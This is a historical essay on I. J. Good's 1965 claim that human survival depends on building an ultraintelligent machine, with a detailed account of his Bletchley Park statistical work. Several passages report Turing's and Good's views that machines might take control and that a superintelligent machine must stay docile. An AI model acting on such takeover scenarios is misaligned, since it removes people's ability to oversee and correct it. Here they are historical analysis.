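# I. J. Good's claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon

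## What did Good write, and when?

I. J. (Irving John) Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician and statistician. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) describes him as one of the founders of modern Bayesian inference, in which one gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. He finished a doctorate at Cambridge in 1941 and went straight to Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. He served there partly as the main statistician, first in a team under the computing pioneer Alan Turing and then in two others, according to *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996). From 1948 to 1964 he worked mostly in government and defence research, and in 1967 he became a professor at Virginia Tech. The director Stanley Kubrick called on him while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to the Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*.

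In artificial intelligence, Good is known mainly for his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

The survival claim is a one-sentence paragraph, and Good gives no argument for it there. He does not say what threatens mankind, how the machine would help, or how soon it must be built. In the next paragraph he turns to engineering and writes that designing such a machine requires understanding more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He offers a theory of the brain as a step towards that. The survival claim thus serves as the motivation for the next fifty pages.

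### What most of the paper is about

The paper is 58 pages long. Almost all the passages people now quote come from the introduction and a section of about four pages on the machine and its value. That section also discusses chess programs and miniature radio transmitters. The longest section, about twenty pages, covers networks of neurons. Others cover communication, document retrieval, and the nature of meaning.

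Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, made of many simple connected units modelled on brain cells. People would teach it much as they teach a child, by reward and punishment. He proposed a learning rule in which a connection that has just helped a unit to fire has a small chance of strengthening by one step, and one that has been idle for a while has a small chance of weakening by one step.

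His theory of how such a network could think starts from the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who suggested that a single element of conscious thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that fire together for about half a second. Good added smaller groups, "subassemblies", which stay active after the assembly breaks up, typically for about ten seconds. The next thought then depends on which subassemblies are still active from the last several thoughts. He illustrates this with people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. They cannot work out the next digit from the last one alone, since every digit occurs many times. But if no six-digit sequence repeats in the stretch they have memorised, the last six digits determine the next one. For example, 415926 is followed by 5. The subassemblies still active from those six digits could jointly trigger the correct next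 digit.

Recall, on this account, resembles a library search, where a reader supplies index terms and the system returns the most probable document. Good writes the relation as

log P(D | W) = log P(D) + I(D : W)

Here P(D) is the probability that document D is the one wanted before the reader gives any terms, P(D | W) is the probability after the reader gives the terms W, and I(D : W) is the logarithm of P(D | W)/P(D). Good points out that this is just Bayes' theorem in another notation. He liked the logarithmic form because independent clues then add up, and a brain or an artificial network might do the adding physically, through the strengths of its connections.

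Good argues that storing the meanings of sentences saves space. If every proposition could be expressed by a hundred different sentences and the brain stored each sentence separately, it would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links instead of one to associate two propositions. Good concludes that the machine's designers cannot ignore semantics, though they need not solve all its problems beforehand, because the network could learn most of it.

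Good's neural theory has no bearing on whether mankind is in danger, so it could be entirely wrong and the survival claim still true, or the reverse. Good also acknowledged that the work was at an early stage. He offered no blueprint, and he thought the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small".

### The intelligence explosion

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The bar is high. A program that beats every human at chess, or even at mathematics, does not meet it, because the definition covers every intellectual activity and asks for a wide margin. From this he gets to his most famous idea in two sentences. Spelled out, the steps are these:

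1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. The better machines can design still better ones, and so on, until human intelligence is left far behind.

Good calls the result an "intelligence explosion" and says it would "unquestionably" happen. He implies the repetition in the fourth step with the word "explosion" but does not state it explicitly.

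The third step follows from the definition and the second step. It also supports a fair argument that the machine could design one better than itself, because if people managed to build the first machine, a much better designer than people should manage to improve on it. This argument still has a gap. Good compares the machine with any single human, but its builders will presumably be a large organisation with many tools. The machine could outclass each of its engineers without outclassing all of them working together.

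The fourth step requires assumptions beyond the definition. Each generation of machines must be enough of an advance to make the next one possible, and the work must go quickly. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the series could continue forever without looking like an explosion. If each new design takes years to manufacture and test, intelligence alone will not speed it up. Good did not address either possibility in 1965.

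Good does answer two other objections. One comes from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replies that the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The other comes from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since there is an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good agrees that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thinks it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could have an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gives no calculation for this substantial engineering claim, but it fits his view, stated later in the paper, that most of the struggle will be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape.

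Good concludes from the intelligence explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...".

The argument predates 1965. Good refers the reader to three of his earlier pieces: a 1951 book review, a 1959 report for IBM and a 1962 chapter. Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), credits the 1959 report with describing the mechanism and the 1965 paper with naming it. He also lists a 1951 forerunner by Turing, who expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long and eventually to take control.

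The 1962 chapter *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* has the fullest of the earlier versions that Good put before a general audience, and its argument is different, starting from a small lizard. If engineers could build a machine with a lizard's latent intelligence, he reasons, they could probably match a human baby's at many times the expense, and the baby Newton's for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage there would be an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before it.

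Good was also more open about doubts in 1962. He wrote that machines might reach a ceiling, becoming fantastically useful for looking things up but producing nothing inspired, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. In an endnote he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as a firm or a country can be too large. This second doubt bears directly on the fourth step, because one obvious way to make a better machine is to make a bigger one. Good thought there were likelier explanations for the facts that suggested such a limit, but he did not rule it out.

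### The forecast

In his conclusions, Good says he thinks it "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it will be the last invention people need to make. He labels the conclusions as primarily his own opinions, and "more probable than not" means only a probability above one half. He does not repeat the control proviso or the survival claim alongside the forecast.

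Three years earlier Good had been more specific, guessing 1978, "for what it is worth". By the time of the longer paper he seems to have settled on a later date. He expected that around 1980 people and computers working closely together would achieve impressive feats, which would attract large grants for further development. The ultraintelligent machine had to come after that. No such machine had been built by the end of the century, so his forecast of the date was wrong. This is little evidence for or against the explosion argument, which describes what would follow if such a machine were built, whenever that happened.

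### Dating the paper

Good developed these ideas before the year given in citations of the paper. According to his footnote on the first page, the paper grew out of two talks, one in October 1962 at a conference on "biocommunications" at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the other in January 1963 at a meeting of the IEEE, the American engineers' institute. The second talk was published as *The Relevance of Semantics to the Economical Construction of an Artificial Intelligence*, a title that matches the technical core of the paper. Good completed a first draft in April 1963 and a "slightly amended" version in May 1964.

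He also thanks Mrs. Euthie Anthony "of IDA" for the typing. IDA is the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American organisation that does military research for the government. Zabell's outline of Good's career lists him as a consultant there from 1962 to 1964. The address under the title is Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, but a curriculum vitae held by Virginia Tech has those posts beginning in 1964. Good therefore wrote the first draft, and probably most of the revision, as a consultant to a defence institute, although the title page suggests he was an Oxford academic.

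The paper appeared in print more than a year later. Good kept at least the references up to date, since the list includes items he marks as in press for 1965. Citations disagree about the year of publication. The computer science bibliography dblp, in its entry for *Advances in Computers, Volume 6* (1965), dates the volume to 1965 and puts Good's paper on pages 31 to 88. Virginia Tech, which reissued Good's *Speculations* (1965) as a technical report in 2005, also gives 1965 as the copyright year. The publisher's page for Alt and Rubinoff's *Advances in Computers* (1966) gives January 1, 1966, and Gwern.net files its scan of Good's *Speculations* (1966) under that year. All of them refer to the same text. The book most likely had a 1965 copyright and went on sale around the turn of the year, though January 1 may also be just what a catalogue shows when nobody recorded the day. The relevant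 years for what Good had in mind are 1962 to 1964.

### The world in which he wrote it

Those were tense years in the Cold War, the long rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that followed the Second World War. Both countries had nuclear weapons, including hydrogen bombs that could each destroy a large city, and missiles that could cross from one continent to the other in about half an hour. Neither could reliably stop an attack, but each could strike back, and each counted on the other's fear of retaliation to keep the peace. Strategists call this deterrence. It gave both governments a strong reason never to start a nuclear war on purpose, but much less protection against a false alarm, an unauthorised launch, or a small conflict that neither side knew how to stop.

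In October 1962, the month of Good's talk in Los Angeles, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island, and for almost two weeks the two countries were perhaps closer to nuclear war than at any other time, until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In 1963, between Good's first and last drafts, the two governments set up a direct teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow. That year they also signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they kept adding to their arsenals.

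## Which danger did Good have in mind?

Good most probably meant nuclear war, though he never says so in the 1965 paper. The evidence comes from a note he wrote in 1998, some of his other writings, and what people around him feared in the early 1960s.

### What the 1965 paper contains

Good never mentions war, bombs, missiles, nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union, the Cold War or peace in the paper. The closest he comes is the phrase "cerebral atomic reactor", a metaphor for the activity of the brain. To explain why one group of firing neurons does not set off the rest until the whole cortex is firing, he suggests that a central region damps the activity when it runs too high, roughly as the controls of a reactor do. He also describes a firing squad, but only to show how the strengths of independent causes add up. He uses "extinction" for something that happens to a memory, and "disastrous"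 for what would follow if every connection in the brain reached its maximum strength.

Good returns to survival only once, in the section on the machine's value, where he writes that the machine will give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". This implies that the chance is worse without it, but he again doesn't say why. A few lines later, he writes that machines will create social problems but might be able to solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". This is the only place in the paper where he says where mankind's troubles come from. By microbes he presumably means disease. Men could start a nuclear war, but they also cause poverty, overcrowding and bad government, and "social problems" would be a strange term for human extinction.

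The word "early" in the survival claim helps identify the danger. Good expected the machine within a few decades, so building it early would matter only if a delay of twenty or thirty years noticeably lowered mankind's chances of survival. Few dangers were that serious over so short a time, and nuclear war is the obvious one. An asteroid, a plague or an ice age might wipe out a species over an indefinitely long future, but such hazards were no reason to hurry in 1963.

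### The 1998 note

Good's clearest later comment on the sentence came more than thirty years afterwards and became public by luck. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from the documentary filmmaker James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, describes how Barrat found it. After Good's death, Barrat went to Blacksburg, Virginia, to talk to people who had known Good, including Leslie Pendleton, who met Good in 1980 and became his assistant and closest friend. Barrat asked her whether Good ever discussed the intelligence explosion. She said that he had changed his mind about it, but that she would have to look through his papers.

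On Barrat's last day in town, Pendleton remembered that the IEEE Computer Society had given Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998 and asked him for a biography as part of his acceptance speech. Good sent one in, playfully written in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Pendleton gave Barrat a copy along with some other papers, and he read it in his car before driving home.

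In the passage that Barrat prints, which has a cut near the start, Good names the 1965 paper and quotes its opening sentence. He writes that those were his words "during the Cold War", and that he now suspects "survival" should have been "extinction". He thinks nobody can stop the machines from taking over, because nations are competing against one another. He compares mankind to lemmings, which in popular legend follow one another over cliffs. He finishes by quoting another line of the 1965 paper, that man will probably construct the "deus ex machina" in his own image. A deus ex machina is the god whom ancient playwrights lowered onto the stage by crane to rescue the characters from a hopeless plot, so Good was already joking in 1965 about the machine as a rescuer.

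I think the phrase "during the Cold War" is the best single piece of evidence that Good meant nuclear war. It more naturally reads as his explanation of why he once believed the claim, and nuclear war was the danger to mankind that people associated with the Cold War. The phrase could be only a date, but the passage already gives the year of the paper, so Good had no need to date the sentence again.

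This evidence has weaknesses. Good was recalling a sentence from more than three decades earlier, he does not use the word "nuclear", and Barrat is the only source for the passage. Barrat also gets details wrong elsewhere, giving Good's birth year as 1915 instead of 1916 and placing his codebreaking in Hut 18 instead of Hut 8. The IEEE Computer Society's award profile of Good lists his posts, honours and childhood discoveries but does not mention survival or extinction.

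Good's change of mind is less useful for identifying the danger, because the reason he gives for it is international competition, which was at least as fierce in 1963. The change would have pointed to nuclear war if he had reasoned that this threat faded when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving only the threat from the machine.

### Sixteen years of Cold War work

Good had three employers between 1948 and 1964, according to the IEEE Computer Society's biography, and all three worked on defence or intelligence.

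- GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, employed him from 1948 to 1959. It is Britain's signals intelligence agency and the successor to the wartime organisation at Bletchley Park. Its staff intercept foreign communications, break the codes where they can, and protect the government's own messages. In those years its main target was the Soviet Union.
- The Admiralty Research Laboratory employed him from 1959 to 1962. This was a naval laboratory at Teddington, near London, whose scientists worked on underwater sound, among other things. Navies use underwater sound to find submarines.
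- The Communications Research Division of IDA, the defence institute whose typist Good thanks in the paper, had him as a consultant from 1962 to 1964. Its mathematicians, based in Princeton, did research on codes for the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ.

Good gave Banks several reasons for going into this work. He did not much like lecturing at Manchester University, and he was discouraged because Cambridge University Press had turned down his first book. He also said that "the Cold War was heating up" and that he thought he could do more good in government service. So the Cold War influenced his choice of career, but this was 1948, a year before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and there was no nuclear standoff yet.

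Good's move to the naval laboratory was closer to an accident. He resigned from GCHQ to take a professorship in Chicago, then changed his mind for personal reasons, but GCHQ had already replaced him. Because the Royal Naval Scientific Service paid GCHQ's scientists, he was still on its payroll, and it found him a place at the laboratory.

Most of what he learned in these jobs is secret. He declined to tell Banks anything about the work at GCHQ and would discuss only one thing from IDA, a book on estimating probabilities. He mentioned an unclassified paper from the naval laboratory on estimating the direction of a random signal, the sort of problem that comes up in listening for a submarine. He also met people who knew a great deal about nuclear weapons. In September 1957 he gave dinner to the physicist Richard Garwin, who was visiting Cheltenham and had designed the first hydrogen bomb device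 that the United States tested. Good remembered the dinner for Garwin's enthusiasm about an experiment in particle physics.

These jobs provide little evidence about the survival claim, because a talented codebreaker was likely to end up in them whether or not he worried about nuclear war. They do make it very unlikely that Good was unaware of the danger. He may have kept quiet about it out of professional habit, but that is a weak explanation, since anyone could discuss nuclear war in 1963 without revealing secrets, and many people did.

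### Did the Cuban missile crisis prompt the sentence?

The timing suggests that Good may have had the Cuban missile crisis in mind. He gave the first of the two talks on which the paper is based in Los Angeles in October 1962. The crisis began for President Kennedy on 16 October, became public when he spoke on television on the evening of 22 October, and ended on 28 October.

Good gives only the month of the talk, so he may have spoken in the first three weeks, before he or his audience had heard of the crisis, or in the last ten days, during it or just after. He does not say whether he opened the talk with the survival claim. The conference was about communication in living things, so he may well have discussed only the brain.

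The published text comes from a draft that Good finished in April 1963, six months after the crisis had brought the world close to nuclear war. Whenever he first thought of the sentence, he chose to open the paper with it after the crisis, and he kept it there when he revised the paper in 1964.

The idea also seems to have been new. In his 1959 report for IBM, Good had written about the fate of the human race, but there the danger came from the machines. Whether the explosion led to a utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled it, and the important thing, in a line that Muehlhauser quotes, was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Good starts the 1962 chapter with Turing's article on whether a computer could think. In a passage that Barrat quotes, he goes on to discuss two problems he expects the machines to cause: overpopulation, by eliminating disease,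 and unemployment, by designing efficient robots. All of these dangers arise only if someone builds the machine.

Something changed between the 1962 chapter and the draft of April 1963. The missile crisis may explain the change, but so may the different purposes of the two pieces. In the chapter Good was discussing what intelligent machines would do to society, whereas in the paper he was proposing to build one at enormous cost and had to justify doing so.

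Good must have known about the conflict between the superpowers before the crisis, since he also put forward a plan for American and Russian machines in 1962. He returned to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), which discusses a proposal for "press-button peace" based on computerised international cooperation. The name reverses "press-button war", then a common phrase for a war fought with nuclear missiles. This shows that Good thought computers could help to prevent such a war, which makes it more likely that he had nuclear war in mind in 1963, though he may have made the connection later.

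### How bad the danger looked at the time

In the early 1960s a sentence about the survival of man hardly needed a footnote. Prominent people had been using such language for years.

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death, warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. In 1961 Russell published a short book on the subject, *Has Man a Future?* He thought that governments had to give up war altogether, because agreements not to use hydrogen bombs would not hold once a war had started.

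The novelist and former scientific civil servant C. P. Snow made a more definite forecast in New York in December 1960, in a speech to American scientists called *The Moral Un-neutrality of Science*. He said it was certain that if the arms race continued and spread to more countries, some of the bombs would go off within ten years at the most. His argument was statistical. With enough weapons in enough hands, an accident, a foolish decision or a madman would eventually set one off, and the forecast did not depend on knowing which. As a statistician, Good would almost certainly have seen the force of this argument if he came across it. Snow was wrong about the ten years, but his forecast assumed no agreement on testing, and the powers reached a partial one in 1963.

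Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reported in *Kennedy* (1965) that the president later put the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war over Cuba at "between one out of three and even". The estimate covered a single fortnight and was a politician's impression, not a calculation. Good could not have read it when he wrote his sentence, but it shows that alarm about nuclear war extended beyond protesters and novelists.

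The nuclear reading has a difficulty, because Snow predicted that some bombs would go off and Kennedy was talking about the chance of war, and neither is the same as the end of mankind. The strategist Herman Kahn had argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that even a war that killed tens of millions of Americans would leave a country that could recover. People who expected extinction mostly pointed to radioactive fallout, as in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), where it drifts south and kills the last survivors in Australia. The theory that smoke from burning cities could chill the whole planet came only in the 1980s. If Good meant literal extinction through nuclear war, as Russell's manifesto shows other serious people did, he was taking the pessimistic side of an open question. He may instead have meant the survival of civilisation, or may not have stopped to distinguish the two.

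### Barrat's explanation and the wider reading

According to Barrat, Good felt that humanity faced many complex problems, such as "the nuclear arms race, pollution, war, and so on", and that only better thinking, from superintelligent machines, could save us. Barrat connects this with Bletchley Park, where machines had helped Good and his colleagues defeat a mortal threat. On this account, perhaps a superintelligent machine could save the world in the 1960s, as a simpler machine had in the 1940s.

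The story is plausible, but the list of problems is Barrat's rather than Good's, and Barrat cites nothing for pollution. In places he is fairly open that the story is his own. He writes of a link "in my mind" between the war work and the paper, and says that Good "might have been" thinking about the hostile Soviet Union, the missile crisis, the assassination of Kennedy and the war in Southeast Asia. Some of the dates do not fit, since Kennedy died in November 1963, seven months after Good had finished the first draft, and the United States sent its first combat troops to Vietnam in 1965. When Good's friend Golde Holtzman told Barrat which three things stirred Good's feelings, the list was the Second World War, the Holocaust and the treatment of Turing, whom a court convicted in 1952 over a homosexual relationship, but not nuclear war.

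Good told Banks in an interview that the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network he had evaluated for IBM, and Hebb's book on the brain had provoked him to write the paper. This explains why most of the paper is about neurons, but not why he thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon.

Even if Barrat's particular list is a guess, Good could still have had a broad set of problems in mind. The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing and a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) that technology had grown too powerful for a world of fixed size, divided into nation states. Nuclear weapons were just one of his examples. He also discussed automation, the deliberate control of climate, and the warming that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have caused. He did not think banning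 technologies would work, and he put his hopes in patience, flexibility and intelligence. Someone who agreed with him might well want a machine that could supply more intelligence.

Pollution is a plausible addition too. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, about pesticide damage, came out in September 1962, a month before the Los Angeles talk. Overpopulation was another popular fear. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a half-serious calculation in *Science* in which the world's population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026.

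The other problems fit the survival claim badly. Good expected intelligent machines to worsen overpopulation by curing disease, so overpopulation can hardly be the danger that makes them necessary. Disease had always existed, and by 1963 antibiotics and vaccines were making it much less deadly. The 1965 paper does not mention pollution. Even in 1970, when Good wrote for the first volume of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, he singled out press-button peace in the abstract. He no doubt hoped the machine would help with many problems, as the phrase about microbes and men suggests, but only war was both urgent and large enough to explain the word "survival".

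How well the claim has aged depends on which danger Good meant. If he meant the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, the reason for haste weakened when the standoff ended, though the weapons remain. If he meant that mankind's powers had outgrown its intelligence, the end of the Cold War changed much less. His 1998 remark favours the nuclear reading, since he described the sentence as something he had said during the Cold War and did not suggest that a wider argument for it still held.

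### Was it just a line to attract money?

Good may have exaggerated the claim, which is his paper's first sentence, because he was concerned about paying for the machine. He says in the introduction that he will consider the machine's value because its cost will be very large. He estimates that simulating all the neurons in a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars, then admits that nobody is likely to provide anything like that sum. Even a much smaller amount, he writes, might be hard to obtain "without first building the machine!"

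These remarks are too frank for a sales pitch. Someone seeking money from a government would not usually joke that he could get it only after finishing the work. Good also did not ask any particular body for funds. He could easily have appealed to the defence establishment, which was paying him at the time, by saying that the Soviet Union might build the machine first. Instead he wrote about the survival of man and did not mention either side in the Cold War.

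He also repeated the claim as part of his argument, giving the machine's contribution to survival as his reason for valuing it so highly. He insisted that his remarks about the machines, though they may look fanciful, seemed to him "very real and urgent". In 1998 he returned to the sentence and said he now suspected it was the wrong way round. He probably enjoyed the drama of the claim in 1963, but he seems to have believed it too.

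## What did codebreaking with Turing contribute?

Good's war work gave him a way to measure evidence that he used for the rest of his life. He also saw an electronic machine succeed when he had expected it to fail. Both experiences may have made it easier for him to believe that a machine could rescue people from a great danger. But his account of how he came to write the 1965 paper begins with artificial neural networks, and tracing the survival claim back to the war is mostly guesswork.

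### Naval Enigma

Good reported to Bletchley Park on 27 May 1941, aged 24, with a doctorate in pure mathematics and no training in statistics. Hugh Alexander, a British chess champion who had helped interview him, met him at the station and told him that Bletchley was beginning to break the German naval cipher. Good joined Hut 8, the section working on that cipher. He told Banks that Turing ran it for about another year. Turing then moved to speech encryption, and Alexander took over.

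The German navy enciphered its messages on the Enigma, a machine with a keyboard and three rotating wheels. An electric current passed through the wheels and turned each letter into another. At least one wheel moved at every keystroke, so the substitution kept changing, and the recipient needed an Enigma set up the same way to read the message. Naval operators chose three wheels from a set of eight, and the order mattered, so there were 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible arrangements, not counting the machine's other settings.

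Turing had designed a machine, the bombe, to search for the settings. The codebreakers guessed some of the words in a message, and the bombe eliminated settings that contradicted the guess. According to Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, a bombe took about 20 minutes to test one wheel arrangement, so it would have needed about 112 hours to test all 336. If the guess was wrong, the search had to start again. Turing therefore invented Banburismus, a paper-and-pencil method that could identify the right-hand wheel when conditions were favourable. Knowing that wheel left 7 × 6 = 42 arrangements, which one bombe could test in 14 hours and ten bombes in less than an hour and a half.

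Codebreakers using Banburismus looked for pairs of messages with sections that the Germans had enciphered with the machine in the same positions. They wrote one message under the other, slid it along, and counted the places where the letters matched. Random letters match about once in 26 places. Ordinary language matches more often because some letters are more common than others, and German naval messages matched about once in 17. When the machine was in the same position for both messages, it turned matching letters into matching letters, so the enciphered text kept this higher rate. From enough correct alignments, the codebreakers could work out when the right-hand wheel had pushed the middle wheel forward. Most of the wheels did this at different letters, so the timing showed which wheel was on the right.

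### Adding up the evidence

A few extra matches might be luck, so Hut 8 needed a way to decide when it had seen enough. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, explains Turing's method. It starts with the Bayes factor, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds on the hypothesis by this factor gives the new odds. Turing used the logarithm of the factor, which Good later called the weight of evidence, so that clerks could add instead of multiplying. His unit was the deciban:

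weight of evidence in decibans = 10 × log₁₀ [ P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ]

Here H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. Ten decibans of evidence multiply the odds of a hypothesis by ten, and three roughly double them. Good thought a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that a person could notice by intuition. The name comes from Banbury, where printers produced tens of thousands of sheets for recording the scores.

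The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the starting odds on the hypothesis into decibans.
2. Score each new piece of evidence, positive if it favours the hypothesis and negative if it counts against it.
3. Add the score to the running total.
4. Stop when the total is high enough to act on or low enough to abandon the hypothesis. Otherwise collect more evidence.

This simplified example uses the two match rates above. Suppose that exactly one of 50 possible alignments of two messages is right. The odds against any particular one are 49 to 1, or −16.9 decibans. Each match scores 10 × log₁₀(26/17), or about +1.85 decibans, and each mismatch scores 10 × log₁₀[(16/17)/(25/26)], or about −0.09. If 180 letters overlap and 14 of them match, the matches add 25.8 decibans and the 166 mismatches subtract 15.4, for a net gain of 10.4. Suppose also that two more pairs of messages must line up in the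 same way if this alignment is right.

| Evidence | Score in decibans | Running total | Odds on the alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before counting | −16.9 | −16.9 | 49 to 1 against |
| First pair, 14 matches in 180 letters | +10.4 | −6.5 | about 4.5 to 1 against |
| Second pair, 11 matches in 120 letters | +10.2 | +3.7 | about 2.3 to 1 in favour |
| Third pair, 12 matches in 100 letters | +14.0 | +17.6 | about 58 to 1 in favour |

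If the codebreakers want odds of at least 50 to 1, or 17 decibans, they can stop after the third pair.

These messages match unusually often. A correct alignment adds only about 0.02 decibans per letter on average, so getting from −17 to +17 would usually take around 1,600 letters of overlap, and Enigma messages had at most 200 letters each. Turing got much more evidence from each pair by giving extra weight to several matches in a row. Such runs are far more common in real text than the single-letter rates imply, because the same word may appear in both messages.

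When Good arrived, the staff of Hut 8 were writing their scores in decibans to one decimal place. He soon suggested counting in half-decibans and rounding to whole numbers, so that most scores became single digits, and he calculated that the rounding would lose little information. He told Banks that this must have saved half the time spent on Banburismus. On a night shift he also noticed that when German operators had to add random letters to the start of a message, they chose some letters too often. About twenty messages were enough to show which of nine enciphering tables was in force that day. He did not think this discovery had mattered much until Joan Murray, a former colleague, wrote to him half a century later that it had become the regular method.

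### Colossus

By the autumn of 1943, new, more powerful bombes had made Banburismus unnecessary. Good moved to the mathematician Max Newman's section, which worked on a different cipher. The German army used this cipher on teleprinter links for long messages between senior commanders, so the messages often contained strategic plans, whereas much Enigma traffic was about immediate operations.

The teleprinter machine represented each character by five signals, each on or off, and scrambled them in two layers. Newman's section used statistics to remove the first layer, and another section removed the second by hand, using its knowledge of German. The designers had made the mistake of having the five wheels that produced the second layer always move or stand still together. As a result, a certain combination of the signals came out one way slightly more often than the other, but this showed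 only when the first layer had been removed correctly. Two of the wheels in the first layer had 41 × 31 = 1,271 possible starting positions between them, and only the right one gave a sequence like the tosses of a slightly bent coin instead of a fair one.

Newman's staff had to find the bent coin among 1,271, which took far too much counting to do by hand. Their first machine for it often broke down, and Good said that some of its faults could be diagnosed by the smell when it was about to catch fire. The engineer Tommy Flowers and his colleagues then built its successor, Colossus, with about 1,500 electronic valves. It was arguably the first large electronic computer to work, though it was not fully general-purpose. Most engineers, and Good too, doubted that a machine with so many valves could be reliable, but Flowers knew that valves rarely fail if they are left on. Colossus was at Bletchley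 by December 1943, according to *Colossus Origins and Originators* (2004). Good recalled, in a passage on Spartacus Educational's *Jack Good*, that it read 5,000 characters a second and produced results almost immediately.

Colossus could count signals, but people had to judge how strongly a count favoured a position, and at first Newman's section got this wrong. Suppose a message gives 1,080 signals to count, and the right position makes 55 per cent of them come out "on". A wrong position gives about 540. The best position gives 606, and a count that high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tries. The staff had 1,271 positions to try, so they divided 30,000 by 1,271 and put the odds in favour of this position at about 23 to 1.

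The staff considered only how rarely a wrong position would score so well, and forgot to compare this with how often the right one would. With the figures above, a score of 606 is worth 33.9 decibans. But the position was one of 1,271, so it started at −31.0 decibans, which leaves a total of 2.9, or odds of about 2 to 1. If no other position comes close, the odds are somewhat better. Zabell simulated the case a thousand times and got average odds of about 3 to 1, the figure Good and his colleagues gave in their secret 1945 history of the section. The staff were therefore pursuing settings that were wrong about one time in four, though they believed the figure was only one in 24. The deciban, which Good brought with him from Hut 8, corrected this error.

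He also drew up decision trees for Colossus, which set out what to run next depending on the last result. According to the IEEE Computer Society's biography, he developed more than half the theory for using the machine and helped design the second version. The mathematicians chose what to count, weighed the result and decided when to stop, while the machine counted faster than any person could. Colossus was essential to the work, but it did none of the thinking that Good later wanted from an ultraintelligent machine.

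### Conversations about thinking machines

Good told Banks that he and Turing discussed "the possibility of machine intelligence and automatic chess" during the war. Turing also taught him the board game Go, and Good kept visiting him to play even after Turing had left Hut 8. Good doesn't say in the interview what they concluded about machine intelligence, and he doesn't mention machines that design better machines or protect mankind.

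Barrat writes correctly that Manchester University recruited both Good and Turing. They worked on computers there after the war, but at different times. Good was there from 1945 to 1948, and Newman hired Turing after Good left. Good and Turing stayed in touch, and Turing read the first draft of *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, which Good wrote in 1946. Good did not tell Banks about any postwar conversations with Turing on thinking machines.

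Turing's published and unpublished talks give a better idea of what he thought by then. In a 1951 talk in Manchester called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he predicted that machines would take control because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. In a BBC broadcast that year, he suggested that people might keep machines subservient by switching off the power at the right moments, but he thought we would still feel humbled as a species.

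Turing's views on machines resemble parts of Good's 1965 paper. Both men expected machines to overtake us quickly, and Turing's remark about the power switch raises the same problem as Good's proviso about keeping the machine under control. But Turing described machines learning from conversation, not designing their successors, and he did not suggest that human survival depended on them. If Good took anything from Turing here, it was probably the general expectation that machines would surpass people, and some unease about it.

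### Secrecy

Good could not have cited his war work in 1965 even if it had inspired the paper. The government required everyone who had served at Bletchley to keep quiet and, if asked, to say they had worked for the Foreign Office. Good was careful to follow the rule. When he introduced the deciban in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), he said that Turing had borrowed the idea from the units of acoustics and electrical engineering, and did not mention Banbury. In 1965, the year of the ultraintelligent machine paper, he also published a list of the properties of what he called "Bayes-Turing factors" in the internal journal of the National Security Agency. The agency did not release the list to the public until 2011.

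Good first said publicly in a lecture in April 1976 that he had worked at Bletchley. He talked about the computers but not the codebreaking, because nobody had told him he could discuss it. Some hints had already appeared in print. Ceruzzi (2022), writing on a mailing list for historians of computing, noted that Good had discussed Colossus in his 1970 paper on the social effects of computers. The historian Brian Randell replied that the paper described the machine in a single paragraph without naming it, and that he had found three earlier brief mentions in print. In *A Turing Enigma*, Randell (2012) describes publishing limited information in 1972 about Turing's work on the codebreaking machines.

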